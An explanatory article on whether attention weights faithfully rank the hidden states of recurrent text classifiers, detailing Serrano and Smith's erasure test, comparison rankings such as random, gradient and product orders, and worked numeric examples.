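# Do attention weights faithfully rank the hidden states of recurrent networks?

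## Attention over LSTM hidden states and what a faithful ranking would mean

In neural networks that process text, attention is a layer that turns a sequence of vectors, usually one per word, into a single vector by taking a weighted average. The network computes new weights for each input. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so they are easy to display over a sentence as a heat map, with darker shading on words with more weight. Researchers have widely read such maps as showing which parts of a text led a model to its answer. Since 2019, researchers have disputed that reading, mostly for text classifiers that apply attention to the output of a recurrent network, typically a long short-term memory network (LSTM).

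### How an LSTM processes a sentence

A text classifier assigns a passage to one of a fixed set of classes, for example positive or negative reviews. It starts by replacing each word with a list of numbers, the word vector. A recurrent network then works through the word vectors in order. At each position it combines the current word vector with the vector it produced one position earlier, and the result is the hidden state for that position. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the simplest version as

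$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the word vector at position $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, $U$ and $W$ are matrices of numbers learned in training, and $g$ is a nonlinear function. Since $h_{t-1}$ itself depends on $h_{t-2}$, and so on back to the start, a hidden state can in principle carry information from the first word of a long document.

In practice simple recurrent networks are bad at this. Their hidden states mostly reflect the last few words, and the training signal tends to shrink towards zero as it passes back through many positions. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, proposed the LSTM as a remedy. It keeps a second vector, the memory cell, alongside the hidden state, and it regulates the traffic between the two with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current word vector and the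 previous hidden state. Multiplying another vector by a gate, entry by entry, lets some entries through and blanks out others. In the form that Jurafsky and Martin describe, one step of an LSTM runs as follows:

1. The forget gate $f_t$ multiplies the old memory cell $m_{t-1}$ and so removes what the network no longer needs.
2. The network computes new content $g_t$ from the current word vector and the previous hidden state. The add gate $i_t$ selects part of it, and the sum is the new memory cell: $m_t = f_t \odot m_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry.
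3. The output gate $o_t$ selects what the hidden state will contain: $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(m_t)$. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

Only $h_t$ goes on to the attention layer.

*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU) as a simpler unit modeled on the LSTM. The GRU also has gates but no separate memory cell. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) describes each new hidden state as a mixture of the previous one and a newly computed candidate, with a gate setting the proportions. The two units play the same role in attention, and some of the main experiments on attention's faithfulness used GRUs.

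A network that runs from left to right has seen only the words up to position $t$ when it produces $h_t$. Most of the classifiers in the dispute are therefore bidirectional. They run one network forwards and a second backwards from the end, then join the two results end to end to form the hidden state for each word. The forward half covers everything up to and including the word, and the backward half covers the word and everything after it, so every hidden state holds some information about the whole sentence, though not equally about every part. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, expected each state to focus on the words around its own position, because recurrent networks represent recent inputs best. Readers should check a model's direction before interpreting its results. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention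 Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) presents its LSTM as running forwards only, and in such a model an early state contains nothing about the words still to come.

### From hidden states to a prediction

The attention formula in most of these classifiers is the additive one from Bahdanau and colleagues. For a single input text it has three steps:

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_a h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

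The first step gives each hidden state a score $e_t$, using a matrix $W_a$ and vectors $b$ and $v$ that the network learns in training. The second step, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_t$ that are positive and sum to 1. The third step uses these weights to average the hidden states into the context vector $c$. When the task involves a second text, such as a question about a passage, the score also depends on a vector for that text, called the query. Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that with only one text, the query is either a learned constant or absent.

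A linear classifier then predicts $\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_o c)$. Multiplying $c$ by the matrix $W_o$ gives one score per class, and a second softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The meaning of "context vector" varies between sources. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) uses it for the learned vector $v$, and Jurafsky and Martin use it for the LSTM's memory cell as well.

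In a toy example, a bidirectional LSTM processes the sentence "not a good film". Each direction contributes one number to each hidden state, compared with a hundred or more in real LSTMs. Positive numbers indicate a negative review.

| Position | Forward half covers | Backward half covers | Hidden state | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | not | not a good film | (0.3, 0.8) | 1.25 | 0.36 |
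| a | not a | a good film | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| good | not a good | good film | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| film | not a good film | film | (0.7, −0.1) | 1.11 | 0.31 |

The scores come from the formula with $W_a$ as the identity matrix, $b = 0$ and $v = (2, 1)$. The score for "not", for example, is 2 × tanh(0.3) + tanh(0.8), or about 1.25. The context vector is the weighted average of the four states, about (0.53, 0.08). If the classifier scores "negative" as the sum of those two numbers and "positive" as minus that sum, the scores are about 0.6 and −0.6, and the softmax gives "negative" a probability of 0.77.

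The state at "good" carries conflicting signals, because its forward half covers "not a good" and its backward half covers only "good film". The second-highest weight falls on the state at "film", a word that expresses no opinion, because the forward half of that state covers the whole phrase.

### How the weights came to serve as explanations

Researchers have read attention weights as a measure of importance since the formula was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues worked on translation, where the network computes a new set of weights for every word it produces. They plotted the weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French along the other, and interpreted the bright cells as marking the source positions that counted for more in each translated word. The grids looked plausible. For example, French reverses the word order of "European Economic Area", and the bright cells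 ran in reverse there too. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, applied one layer of attention to the words of each sentence and another to the sentences of the document. They also printed the weights, as a sign that the network was picking out informative words and sentences.

By the end of the decade, using attention weights to explain models was routine. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) quote as typical a 2016 remark that attention is an important way to explain how neural models work, and they concede in a footnote that one of them had presented attention this way himself. Convenience surely helped, since attention supplies exactly one number per word. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested the assumption, so they compared the weights with other measures of importance and tried substituting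 different weights. Serrano and Smith, working independently in the same year, asked a narrower question about the attention layer alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) soon replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting that the conclusion depends on how one defines explanation and that the earlier experiments had assumed a demanding definition.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

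Serrano and Smith treat a set of attention weights as an importance ranking of the hidden states. If state $i$ has a higher weight than state $j$, then state $i$ should matter more to the model's output. In the toy sentence, the implied order from most to least important is "not", "film", "good", "a". The ranking covers only order, so a weight of 0.36 need not mean 3.6 times the importance of a weight of 0.10. It applies to the output the model actually gave, even if that output is wrong. If the model labels a glowing review negative, a faithful ranking orders the hidden states by how much they mattered to that negative label.

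A stronger claim is that the weights rank the *words* of the input. Heat maps suggest this by shading words, and Jain and Wallace set out to test this assumption. But each weight multiplies a hidden state, and a bidirectional LSTM has already mixed other words into that state. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) attributes the weight to the word in its context. In the toy sentence, even if the weights rank the states correctly, a reader who sees "film" shaded darker than "good" would be wrong to conclude that the word "film" drove the verdict, because what that state contributes comes largely from "not a good". Bastings and Filippova conclude that someone who wants to know which words mattered should use methods that trace the prediction back to the input.

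Another claim is that the attention weights are the *only* valid explanation of a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if very different weights would have produced the same output, it is misleading to explain the output by the weights that happened to occur. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that people offer attention as one explanation among possible others, and that a second explanation does not make the first false. They also pointed out that alternatives arise easily. A two-class model reduces its whole input to one number, and the average text in one common collection of film reviews has 179 words, hence 179 hidden states to average, so many weightings will give the same result. This is a good objection to requiring a unique explanation, but it does not make a bad ranking faithful. If the states with high weights had little to do with the output, the weights are an inaccurate description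 of the model whether or not other weightings exist.

The claim about hidden states is the weakest of the three, and Serrano and Smith call it the lowest standard that one might expect attention to meet. It leaves aside how the encoder processed the words and concerns only the steps from a weight to the output, which are one multiplication, one sum and a linear classifier. The standard is also easier to meet because any ranking assumes that the ranked items contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, report that heat maps rely on this assumption, without endorsing it. The assumption is plainly doubtful for words, as "not" and "good" show, but it comes much closer to holding for hidden states in these classifiers, because the class scores are a weighted sum with a separate term for each state. If attention misranks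 even the hidden states, the usual reason for trusting its ranking of words is gone, since a weight affects the output only through its own state. However, ranking the states correctly would not show that attention also ranks the words correctly.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's real reasoning, so a ranking can be plausible without being faithful. Mohankumar and colleagues define faithfulness for attention much as Serrano and Smith do, calling the weights faithful if a higher weight means a greater impact on the prediction.

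Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that prints a heat map next to each prediction. When the prediction is correct, the system highlights random content words. When it is wrong, the system highlights random punctuation. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking maps. The maps would therefore be useful, and those for correct predictions would look plausible, but none would be faithful, because they wouldn't show which words the model had used. A faithful map can also look implausible. In a recurrent network, the state at a full stop may hold a summary of the sentence, and the prediction may depend on it, so a heavy weight there could be faithful even though it looks absurd on a heat map.

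Asking people whether the highlighted words make sense therefore does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out both human judgement and correct labels, since both bring in ideas about what the model *should* have done. The literature does not always follow this rule. Tutek and Šnajder first define a faithful measure as one that represents the true reasoning behind the decision, then refine this with a hypothetical oracle that sorts words into relevant and irrelevant as a human reader would. Under the second definition, a model that relies on a quirk of its training data could never have a faithful explanation, because no human reader would call the quirk relevant. Results that rely on this definition are better read as results about plausibility.

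*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, extends the distinction to explanations written in ordinary language. It adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and different proxies may give different results. The erasure test, which removes hidden states from the highest weight down until the prediction changes, is one such proxy. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against expecting a yes or no answer from any of these tests. Because an explanation simplifies the model, some input will always show it to be wrong, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This question suits a ranking of hidden states, which can be much better than chance and still place some of the states that mattered most near the bottom.

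## How the erasure test works, step by step

Serrano and Smith's erasure test assumes that a good importance ranking should place a small set of states that explains the decision at the top. The test removes states from a trained model in ranked order, without changing the model's parameters, until the decision changes. The more states it has to remove, the worse the ranking.

### The procedure

For one input text with $n$ hidden states, the test runs as follows:

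1. Run the whole model once. Save the hidden states, the attention weights and the class with the highest score, which is the recorded decision.
2. Rank the states by attention weight, from highest to lowest.
3. Set the weight of the highest-ranked remaining state to zero.
4. Divide each of the other weights by their sum, so that they sum to 1 again.
5. Average the saved hidden states with the new weights, and run only the classifier on the resulting context vector.
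6. If the recorded decision still has the highest score, go back to step 3.
7. At the first decision flip, stop and record the fraction erased, which is the number of erased states divided by $n$.

Testing a different ranking, such as a random one, changes only step 2. The remaining states keep their attention weights no matter what order the tester erases states in.

If $E$ is the set of states erased so far, step 4 gives each remaining state $i$ the weight

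$$\alpha_i^{(E)} = \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{j \notin E} \alpha_j}$$

In code, it is safer to add up the remaining weights than to subtract the erased ones from 1. In a long text, the remaining weights can become so small that the rounding error in the subtraction is larger than their sum.

The procedure takes little computation. The recurrent network runs once per text, and each later pass needs only a weighted average and one matrix multiplication, so the tester can check for a flip after erasing each state, even in texts of several hundred words.

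Each text yields one fraction, and Serrano and Smith use box plots to show the spread of these fractions over a whole test set. The fraction is always at least $1/n$, which matters for short inputs. Some of their models are hierarchical, like that of Yang and colleagues. In these, they test only the final attention layer, where the ranked items are sentences. Their Amazon reviews average 4.3 sentences each, and for a review with four sentences, the only possible results are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.

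Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, also reports how much of the original attention weight the test had erased by the time of the flip. This guards against a misreading that could arise from counting states alone. Two rankings might agree on all the heavy states and differ only among states with tiny weights. The count could then make the attention ranking look much worse than its rival, even though a person reading a heat map would not notice the differences.

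### Reasons for the design

Serrano and Smith rescale the weights because zeroing some of them would otherwise shrink the context vector towards zero. The classifier was trained only on averages whose weights summed to 1, so its response to a shrunken vector might be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. The rescaled weights are the same as those the softmax would have produced if the erased states had been left out.

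How much the rescaling matters depends on whether the classifier has a bias, which is a separate constant added to each class's score. Without a bias, shrinking the context vector shrinks all the class scores by the same factor, so the highest-scoring class stays the same and only the probabilities move closer together. If there is a bias, the constants stay the same size while the rest of each score shrinks, so the decision drifts towards the class with the largest constant. Some decisions would then flip because a lot of weight had been removed, regardless of which states had held it.

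Erasing at the attention layer tests that layer separately from the encoder, the recurrent network that produces the hidden states. The encoder's output stays fixed, so every change in the prediction comes from the change in the weights. In the toy sentence "not a good film", the attention order is "not", "film", "good", "a". Erasing the state at "not" and then the state at "film" leaves the prediction negative, because the forward half of the state at "good" still covers "not a good". The prediction flips only at the third erasure, that of the state at "good", which gives a fraction of 0.75. Deleting the *word* "not" from the text would be a different experiment, because the network would process "a good film" from the start, which would change the forward half of every remaining state and the attention weights.

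Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, remove words instead of hidden states, because they take an importance score to belong to the input word. Their version tests the stronger claim that attention ranks words. It is also slower, since the whole model has to run again after each removal. To save time, *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) checks for a flip only once per 5% of the text's length, which makes the measured fractions coarser. The names of the measures don't distinguish the versions. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, defines the "fraction of tokens" measure by the removal of tokens (words or pieces of words), while Serrano and Smith's fraction counts erased hidden states. Comparing two published fractions therefore requires knowing what the researchers removed.

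The test compares the model's output only with the model's own earlier output, so it needs no true labels, and the model doesn't have to be especially accurate. Serrano and Smith's hierarchical GRU model for film reviews chose the correct rating from ten options only 50.3% of the time, and they note that their analysis doesn't depend on accuracy.

Researchers often check explanation methods on texts where they know which words the model must have used. Serrano points out that this isn't possible for hidden states, because nobody knows how the encoder has moved and combined the information from separate words. Any of the states could come first in the correct ranking. The fraction erased in one order therefore means little without the fraction for another order to compare it with.

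### When the decision flips in a two-class model

For a model with two classes and a linear classifier, a simple condition determines when the flip occurs. Let $s$ be the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative", so that the model predicts "positive" when $s$ is above zero. Because the classifier is linear, $s = w \cdot c + b$, where $c$ is the context vector, $w$ is the difference between the classifier's weight vectors for the two classes, and $b$ is the difference between their biases. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the bias can move inside the sum:

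$$s = w \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b = \sum_i \alpha_i (w \cdot h_i + b) = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i$$

Here the per-state score $z_i = w \cdot h_i + b$ is the score the model would give if state $i$ held all the attention. Tutek and Šnajder rewrite the output of their LSTM classifiers in the same way to see what each state contributes.

Getting from there to erasure takes one more line of algebra. After the test has erased the states in $E$ and rescaled the rest, the score is

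$$s_E = \frac{\sum_{i \notin E} \alpha_i z_i}{\sum_{i \notin E} \alpha_i}$$

The denominator is a sum of positive weights, so it cannot affect the sign. The decision flips when $\sum_{i \notin E} \alpha_i z_i$, the sum of the products over the remaining states, changes sign. For a positive decision, this happens once the products of the erased states add up to more than the original score. The tester can therefore find the flip by subtracting products from the original score one at a time, without rescaling the remaining weights, as long as each $z_i$ includes the bias.

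With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to the difference in score between the recorded class and each other class. The decision flips as soon as any of these differences turns negative. If the classifier itself has a nonlinear layer, the shortcut fails and the full procedure is needed.

As an invented example, take a text with five states, listed in order of attention weight:

| State | Attention weight | Per-state score | Product | Sum of products still remaining after its erasure |
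|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.75 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.15 | |
| 4 | 0.06 | −2.0 | −0.12 | |
| 5 | 0.04 | −1.5 | −0.06 | |

The five products sum to 0.62, so the model predicts "positive". Erasing state 1 takes away 0.20 and leaves 0.42, which is still positive. Erasing state 2 takes away another 0.75 and leaves −0.33. The decision therefore flips after two of the five states are erased, a fraction of 0.40. Those two states held 0.75 of the attention weight.

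After state 1 is erased, rescaling doubles the remaining weights to 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08, and the score becomes 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. Erasing the state with half of the attention makes the model more confident, raising the probability of "positive" from 0.65 to 0.70. This happens because the score is a weighted average of the per-state scores, and state 1's score of 0.4 is below the average of 0.62. In general, erasing a state moves the score away from that state's per-state score, and the move is bigger for states with more weight. After the second erasure, the score is −0.33 / 0.25 = −1.32, and the probability of "positive" drops to 0.21.

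### The last state and the excluded inputs

If only one state is left and the decision still hasn't changed, erasing that state would make step 4 divide zero by zero. Serrano and Smith instead give the classifier a vector of zeros in place of the context vector, a choice they describe as arbitrary. The classifier then outputs only its biases, so it picks the same class for every text. If that class differs from the recorded decision, the test counts a flip and the fraction erased is 1. Otherwise the decision never flips, and they exclude the text from the analysis. They also exclude texts with only one item in the final attention layer, since one item has only one possible order.

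A fraction of exactly 1 therefore means that the decision changed only when every state in the ranking had been erased, leaving the zero vector, so the flip reflects the classifier's biases. In a two-class model, the flip condition rules out an earlier flip if all the per-state scores have the same sign, because every partial sum of products then has that sign too. This holds for any order of erasure, so such a text cannot be used to tell a good ranking from a bad one.

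The zero vector causes more trouble when the classifier has no bias, as in Mohankumar and colleagues' model. All the class scores are then zero, and the predicted class depends on how the software breaks ties. Many libraries return the first class in the list. In a two-class model, the unflipped texts from the second class would then all count as flips at a fraction of 1, and those from the first class would all drop out. Swapping the order of the classes would reverse this. A tester can avoid the problem by reporting separately how many texts reached the zero vector.

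Excluding texts whose decision never flips can also distort a comparison between rankings, because a decision may flip under one order and not another. Suppose a text has two states, one with weight 0.9 and a per-state score of 3, the other with weight 0.1 and a per-state score of −1. The model predicts "positive". Erasing the heavy state first flips the decision, for a fraction of 0.50. Erasing the light state first leaves a score of 3, and if the zero vector also gives "positive", the decision never flips. Dropping this text from only the second ranking's results would hide one of that ranking's failures. A fairer comparison uses the same texts for both rankings and, when only one ranking fails to flip the decision, records a fraction of 1 for that ranking.

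### Erasing a single state

Serrano and Smith also run a simpler test, which erases one state per run and checks only the top of the ranking. They erase the state with the highest attention weight, rescale the remaining weights and record the new output. Then they restore the original weights and repeat this with a state chosen at random from the rest of the text. If attention ranks the states well, the first erasure should usually have the larger effect, which they measure in two ways.

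One measure is the decision flip. Each text falls into one of four groups, depending on which of the two erasures changes the decision. For the hierarchical GRU model on film reviews, Serrano and Smith found these shares:

| | Random state flips the decision | Random state does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Top state flips the decision** | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| **Top state does not** | 1.4% | 84.2% |

The informative texts are those where exactly one of the two erasures flips the decision. Only erasing the top state did so in 12.2% of all texts, and only erasing the random state did so in 1.4%, which favours attention. But in 84.2% of texts neither erasure flipped the decision, so comparing flips cannot tell the two states apart. The full procedure partly fills this gap because it keeps erasing states until the decision flips.

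The other measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which describes how far apart two probability distributions are. Let $p$ be the model's original class probabilities, $q$ the probabilities after an erasure, and $m = (p + q)/2$ their average. Then

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

where $k$ runs over the classes. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69 with natural logarithms, when they have no class in common. Serrano and Smith compute it once for the top state $i^*$ and once for the random state $r$, and take the difference:

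$$\Delta \mathrm{JS} = \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\{i^*\}}) - \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\{r\}})$$

A positive difference means that erasing the top state changed the output more than erasing the other state did. This difference is plotted against the gap between the two attention weights, because a negative value is evidence against the attention ranking only if the gap is sizeable. When the weights are nearly equal, they barely distinguish the two states in importance, so either a positive or a negative difference is acceptable.

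The two measures can disagree sharply. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that flips show whether the prediction crossed a class boundary, but not how much the probability changed. If an erasure lowers the probability of the winning class from 0.95 to 0.55 in a two-class model, the decision stays the same, though the divergence is about 0.12. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the decision with a divergence of only 0.0002. The divergence, in turn, doesn't show whether a change strengthens or weakens the original decision. In the five-state example, erasing state 1 strengthens it but still gives a small positive divergence, about 0.001.

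Later work often keeps the single erasure and drops the random state. Chrysostomou and Aletras report the percentage of predictions that flip when they remove the most important word, and *Towards Transparent AI* lists this as a standard measure. A higher percentage is better, unlike the fraction erased, which should be low.

Without the random state, a low percentage is hard to judge, because the ranking may be poor or there may be many decisions that no single removal could change. *Reading Why* (Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak, 2026) addresses this by also reporting a ceiling, the percentage of answers that removing some single word could change. Removing the model's top-ranked word changed the answer for 44% of sentence pairs, against a ceiling of 53%. Computing the same ceiling for hidden states takes only $n$ runs of the classifier per text.

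## Rankings to compare with: random order, gradients and the best possible order

The fraction of hidden states that must be erased to flip a decision depends on how widely the evidence is spread over the states as well as on the order of erasure, so the fraction alone can't show how well attention ranked them. Suppose a tester erases states in order of attention weight and the decision flips after 15 of 20, a fraction of 0.75. Attention ranked the states very badly if erasing one particular state would have been enough, but no ranking could have done better if no set of fewer than 15 states could have flipped the decision.

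Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show the problem using a related score and two models simple enough that the true ranking is known. Each model computes a weighted sum of four features, all equal to 1. The coefficients are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. Removing the features one by one, from the largest coefficient to the smallest, and averaging the total drop in output after each removal gives 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, although the ranking is perfect in both. They suspect that scores based on decision flips share this weakness, since a model that relies on few features needs few removals to change its decision.

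Comparisons within one model are safer than comparisons between models. When Edin and colleagues rescaled the scores of twelve transformer models using the best and worst values possible for each input, the order of the models often changed, but the order of the explanation methods within a model mostly stayed the same. A test of attention should therefore use the same model and text for every ranking it compares.

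### The smallest flipping set

The ideal comparison is with the smallest flipping set, which is the smallest set of hidden states whose erasure changes the decision. Serrano and Smith call this the gold standard for their test but do not compute it, because finding it could require testing all $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets of a text's $n$ states. That is about a million subsets for 20 states, and about $8 \times 10^{53}$ for a film review of 179 words.

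A tester can try single states first, then pairs, then triples, and stop at the first set that flips the decision. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, describe this search for the words of a document and consider it practical only for very short documents. With 179 states, there are about 956,000 sets of up to three. Testing them all is feasible when each set takes one run of the classifier, but there are 1.4 billion sets of exactly five.

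The search is hard to shorten in general, because a set of erasures can fail to flip the decision even when a smaller set within it would succeed. In the five-state example from the previous section, the products of attention weight and per-state score were 0.20, 0.75, −0.15, −0.12 and −0.06. Erasing only state 2 leaves a sum of −0.13, so the decision flips to "negative". Erasing state 3 as well raises the sum to 0.02, and the decision returns to "positive".

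Complexity theory supports this pessimism for neural networks as a whole. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study whether changing at most $k$ input features can alter a decision. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for networks with hidden layers, so no known method solves it fast in every case. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that for related explanations of single predictions, even approximation with a bounded error is intractable. Both results concern the inputs to a whole network. The problem is much easier for hidden states that pass only through an average and a linear classifier.

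Serrano and Smith instead compare attention with three rankings that are easier to compute. If erasing hidden states in another ranking's order flips the decision after fewer erasures, attention's order is certainly not the best one for that text. If attention's order needs fewer erasures, it is better than the other ranking but may still be far from the best.

### Random order

A random ranking puts the states in a uniformly random order. A ranking that can't beat it is useless for finding the states that the decision depends on. If attention beats it, that shows only that the weights carry some information about which states matter.

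The floor is higher than one might guess. Suppose the decision flips exactly when the last of $m$ required states has gone, for instance because any one of them is enough to uphold it. In a random order, these $m$ states divide the other $n - m$ into $m + 1$ gaps, which have the same expected length. The last required state comes after $m$ of the gaps, so its expected position is

$$m + m \cdot \frac{n-m}{m+1} = \frac{m(n+1)}{m+1}$$

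With 20 states in random order and one required state, the expected position is 10.5, a fraction of about 0.53. With three required states it is 15.75, or 0.79. A perfect ranking would need fractions of 0.05 for one required state and 0.15 for three. In long texts the random fraction approaches $m/(m+1)$, so three required states among several hundred give about 0.75. An attention ranking that scores 0.60 on such a text is better than chance, but it still places at least one of the three states more than halfway down.

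A single random order gives a noisy estimate of this floor. In the five-state example, the number of erasures ranges from one to five depending on the order, and the fraction erased has a standard deviation of 0.31. Averaging ten random orders of the same text reduces the error to about 0.10. For short inputs, the tester can run every order. Four sentences, for example, have only 24 possible orders.

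### Gradient and product rankings

The gradient ranking orders the states by how fast the winning class's probability rises with each attention weight. The tester takes the derivative of that probability with respect to one weight, holding the others fixed, and sorts the derivatives from highest to lowest. The signs stay, so states that count against the decision come last. In a two-class model with a linear classifier that has predicted "positive" with probability $p$, the derivative is

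$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \alpha_i} = p(1-p)\,(w \cdot h_i)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every state, and the per-state score $z_i$ is $w \cdot h_i$ plus a constant bias. The gradient ranking is therefore the order of the per-state scores, regardless of how much attention each state received. A state with a weight of 0.001 and a per-state score of 5 ranks above a state with a weight of 0.6 and a score of 2, although the first contributes 0.005 to the model's total score and the second contributes 1.2. This may be why the top gradient state flipped the decision less often than the top attention state in 14 of Serrano and Smith's 24 models.

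If the gradient ranking flips decisions sooner over a whole test set, the size of the attention weights is a worse guide to importance than a ranking that ignores their size. This would be stronger evidence against attention than if a method that uses the weights flipped decisions sooner.

The product ranking multiplies each derivative by its attention weight and sorts the results. A state ranks first only if it has a sizeable weight and strongly favours the predicted class. If ranking by attention weight alone does worse than this, it shows that the weights lack information about what the states contain and that adding this information improves the order.

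Part of the missing information is the sign, since a state with a large weight may make the predicted class less probable. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) test for this in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* by removing the item with the largest weight and checking whether the predicted class becomes more probable. Their models include LSTMs with additive attention. Raw attention failed this test more often than the other kinds of explanation they tested, and multiplying it by the gradient greatly reduced the failures.

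### Why the product order is best with two classes

For two classes and a linear classifier, sorting by $\alpha_i z_i$ finds the smallest flipping set without a search. A positive decision flips when the products of the remaining states add up to less than zero. Erasing the $k$ states with the largest products leaves the smallest sum, so if any set of $k$ states flips the decision, the top $k$ do too. Erasing states in this order therefore flips the decision with the fewest erasures. States with negative products never belong to the smallest set, because erasing them raises the sum. For a negative decision, the signs reverse.

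Martens and Provost proved the equivalent result for words in linear document classifiers, where the product is a word's coefficient times its value. Barceló and colleagues use the same argument to show that their problem is easy for a network without hidden layers. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) derives a similar rule for another type of word explanation. The rule adds words in descending order of their products until they reach a threshold.

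In those word models, the bias stays fixed as words disappear, but in the erasure test each $z_i$ includes it. The derivative leaves the bias out, so attention times gradient gives $\alpha_i(w \cdot h_i)$ instead of $\alpha_i z_i$. The two orders are certain to agree only if the classifier has no bias. In the five-state example, the gradient version puts state 1 ahead of state 2, and so needs a second erasure, only if the bias is below −2.2. Ranking the states by $\alpha_i z_i$ itself gives the true minimum number of erasures.

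With no bias, or a small one, the rankings for that example compare as follows:

| Ranking | Order of erasure | States erased before the flip | Fraction erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Attention | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Random | average of all 120 orders | 3.3 | 0.66 |

Attention does better than random order here, but it doesn't give the best possible order. It ranks state 1 first because that state has the largest weight, 0.50, but its score is 0.4, so the product is only 0.20. State 2 has a larger product because it has half the weight but more than seven times the score.

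The random average is above the 3.0 that the formula gives for one required state because the decision sometimes survives the removal of state 2. It never flips before state 2 is removed, but if state 3 is removed early, state 1 can sometimes keep the decision positive without state 2. The average also relies on the zero vector being classified as "negative", since in about 32% of the orders the decision flips only once every state has been removed. If the zero vector were classified as "positive", recording those orders as 1 would keep the average at 0.66, while dropping them would lower it to 0.50.

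### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a state has a separate product for each alternative to the predicted class, but the derivative of the predicted class's probability combines all the alternatives, giving more influence to the more probable ones. The product ranking can therefore place a state that slightly supports the predicted class against every alternative above a state whose removal alone would change the prediction to one of them.

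An invented text with three hidden states shows how this happens. The model predicts class A over classes B and C, and the classifier has no bias term.

| State | Product for A against B | Product for A against C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| **Sum** | **1.0** | **1.2** |

The probabilities of classes A, B and C are about 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18. Weighting the two columns by the probabilities of B and C ranks state 1 first, with 0.36 against 0.23 for state 2. Erasing state 1 still leaves A ahead of B by 0.1 and of C by 0.3, so the product ranking needs a second erasure to change the predicted class. Erasing state 2 alone would have put C ahead of A by 0.1.

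Treating each rival class as a separate two-class problem solves this. If the model predicts A, the tester sorts the states by their products against B and counts the erasures until B overtakes A, then does the same for C and keeps the lower count. This is the exact size of the smallest flipping set, because only one rival has to overtake A to flip the prediction. Serrano and Smith's models have five or ten classes and a linear final layer, so four or nine sorts per text would have found the smallest flipping sets, which they thought would take too much computation.

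This method no longer works if the classifier has a nonlinear layer or the test removes words instead of states, so the tester has to search for the best order. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, use beam search, which builds an order one item at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. The resulting fraction is achievable, but a better order may exist.

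### Comparing rankings text by text

Texts differ so much in how many erasures they need that the distributions of fractions for two rankings can overlap even when one ranking consistently flips the decision sooner. The tester should therefore compare the rankings on each text and count how often attention flips the decision sooner, later, or at the same point. Serrano and Smith report such counts for attention and the gradient ranking. Ties should have their own column, since many short texts allow only three or four possible fractions.

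The comparison with random ranking should use each text's average over several random orders. In the five-state example, a single random order has a 20% chance of beating attention and a 15% chance of tying with it, but attention's 0.40 is clearly better than the random average of 0.66.

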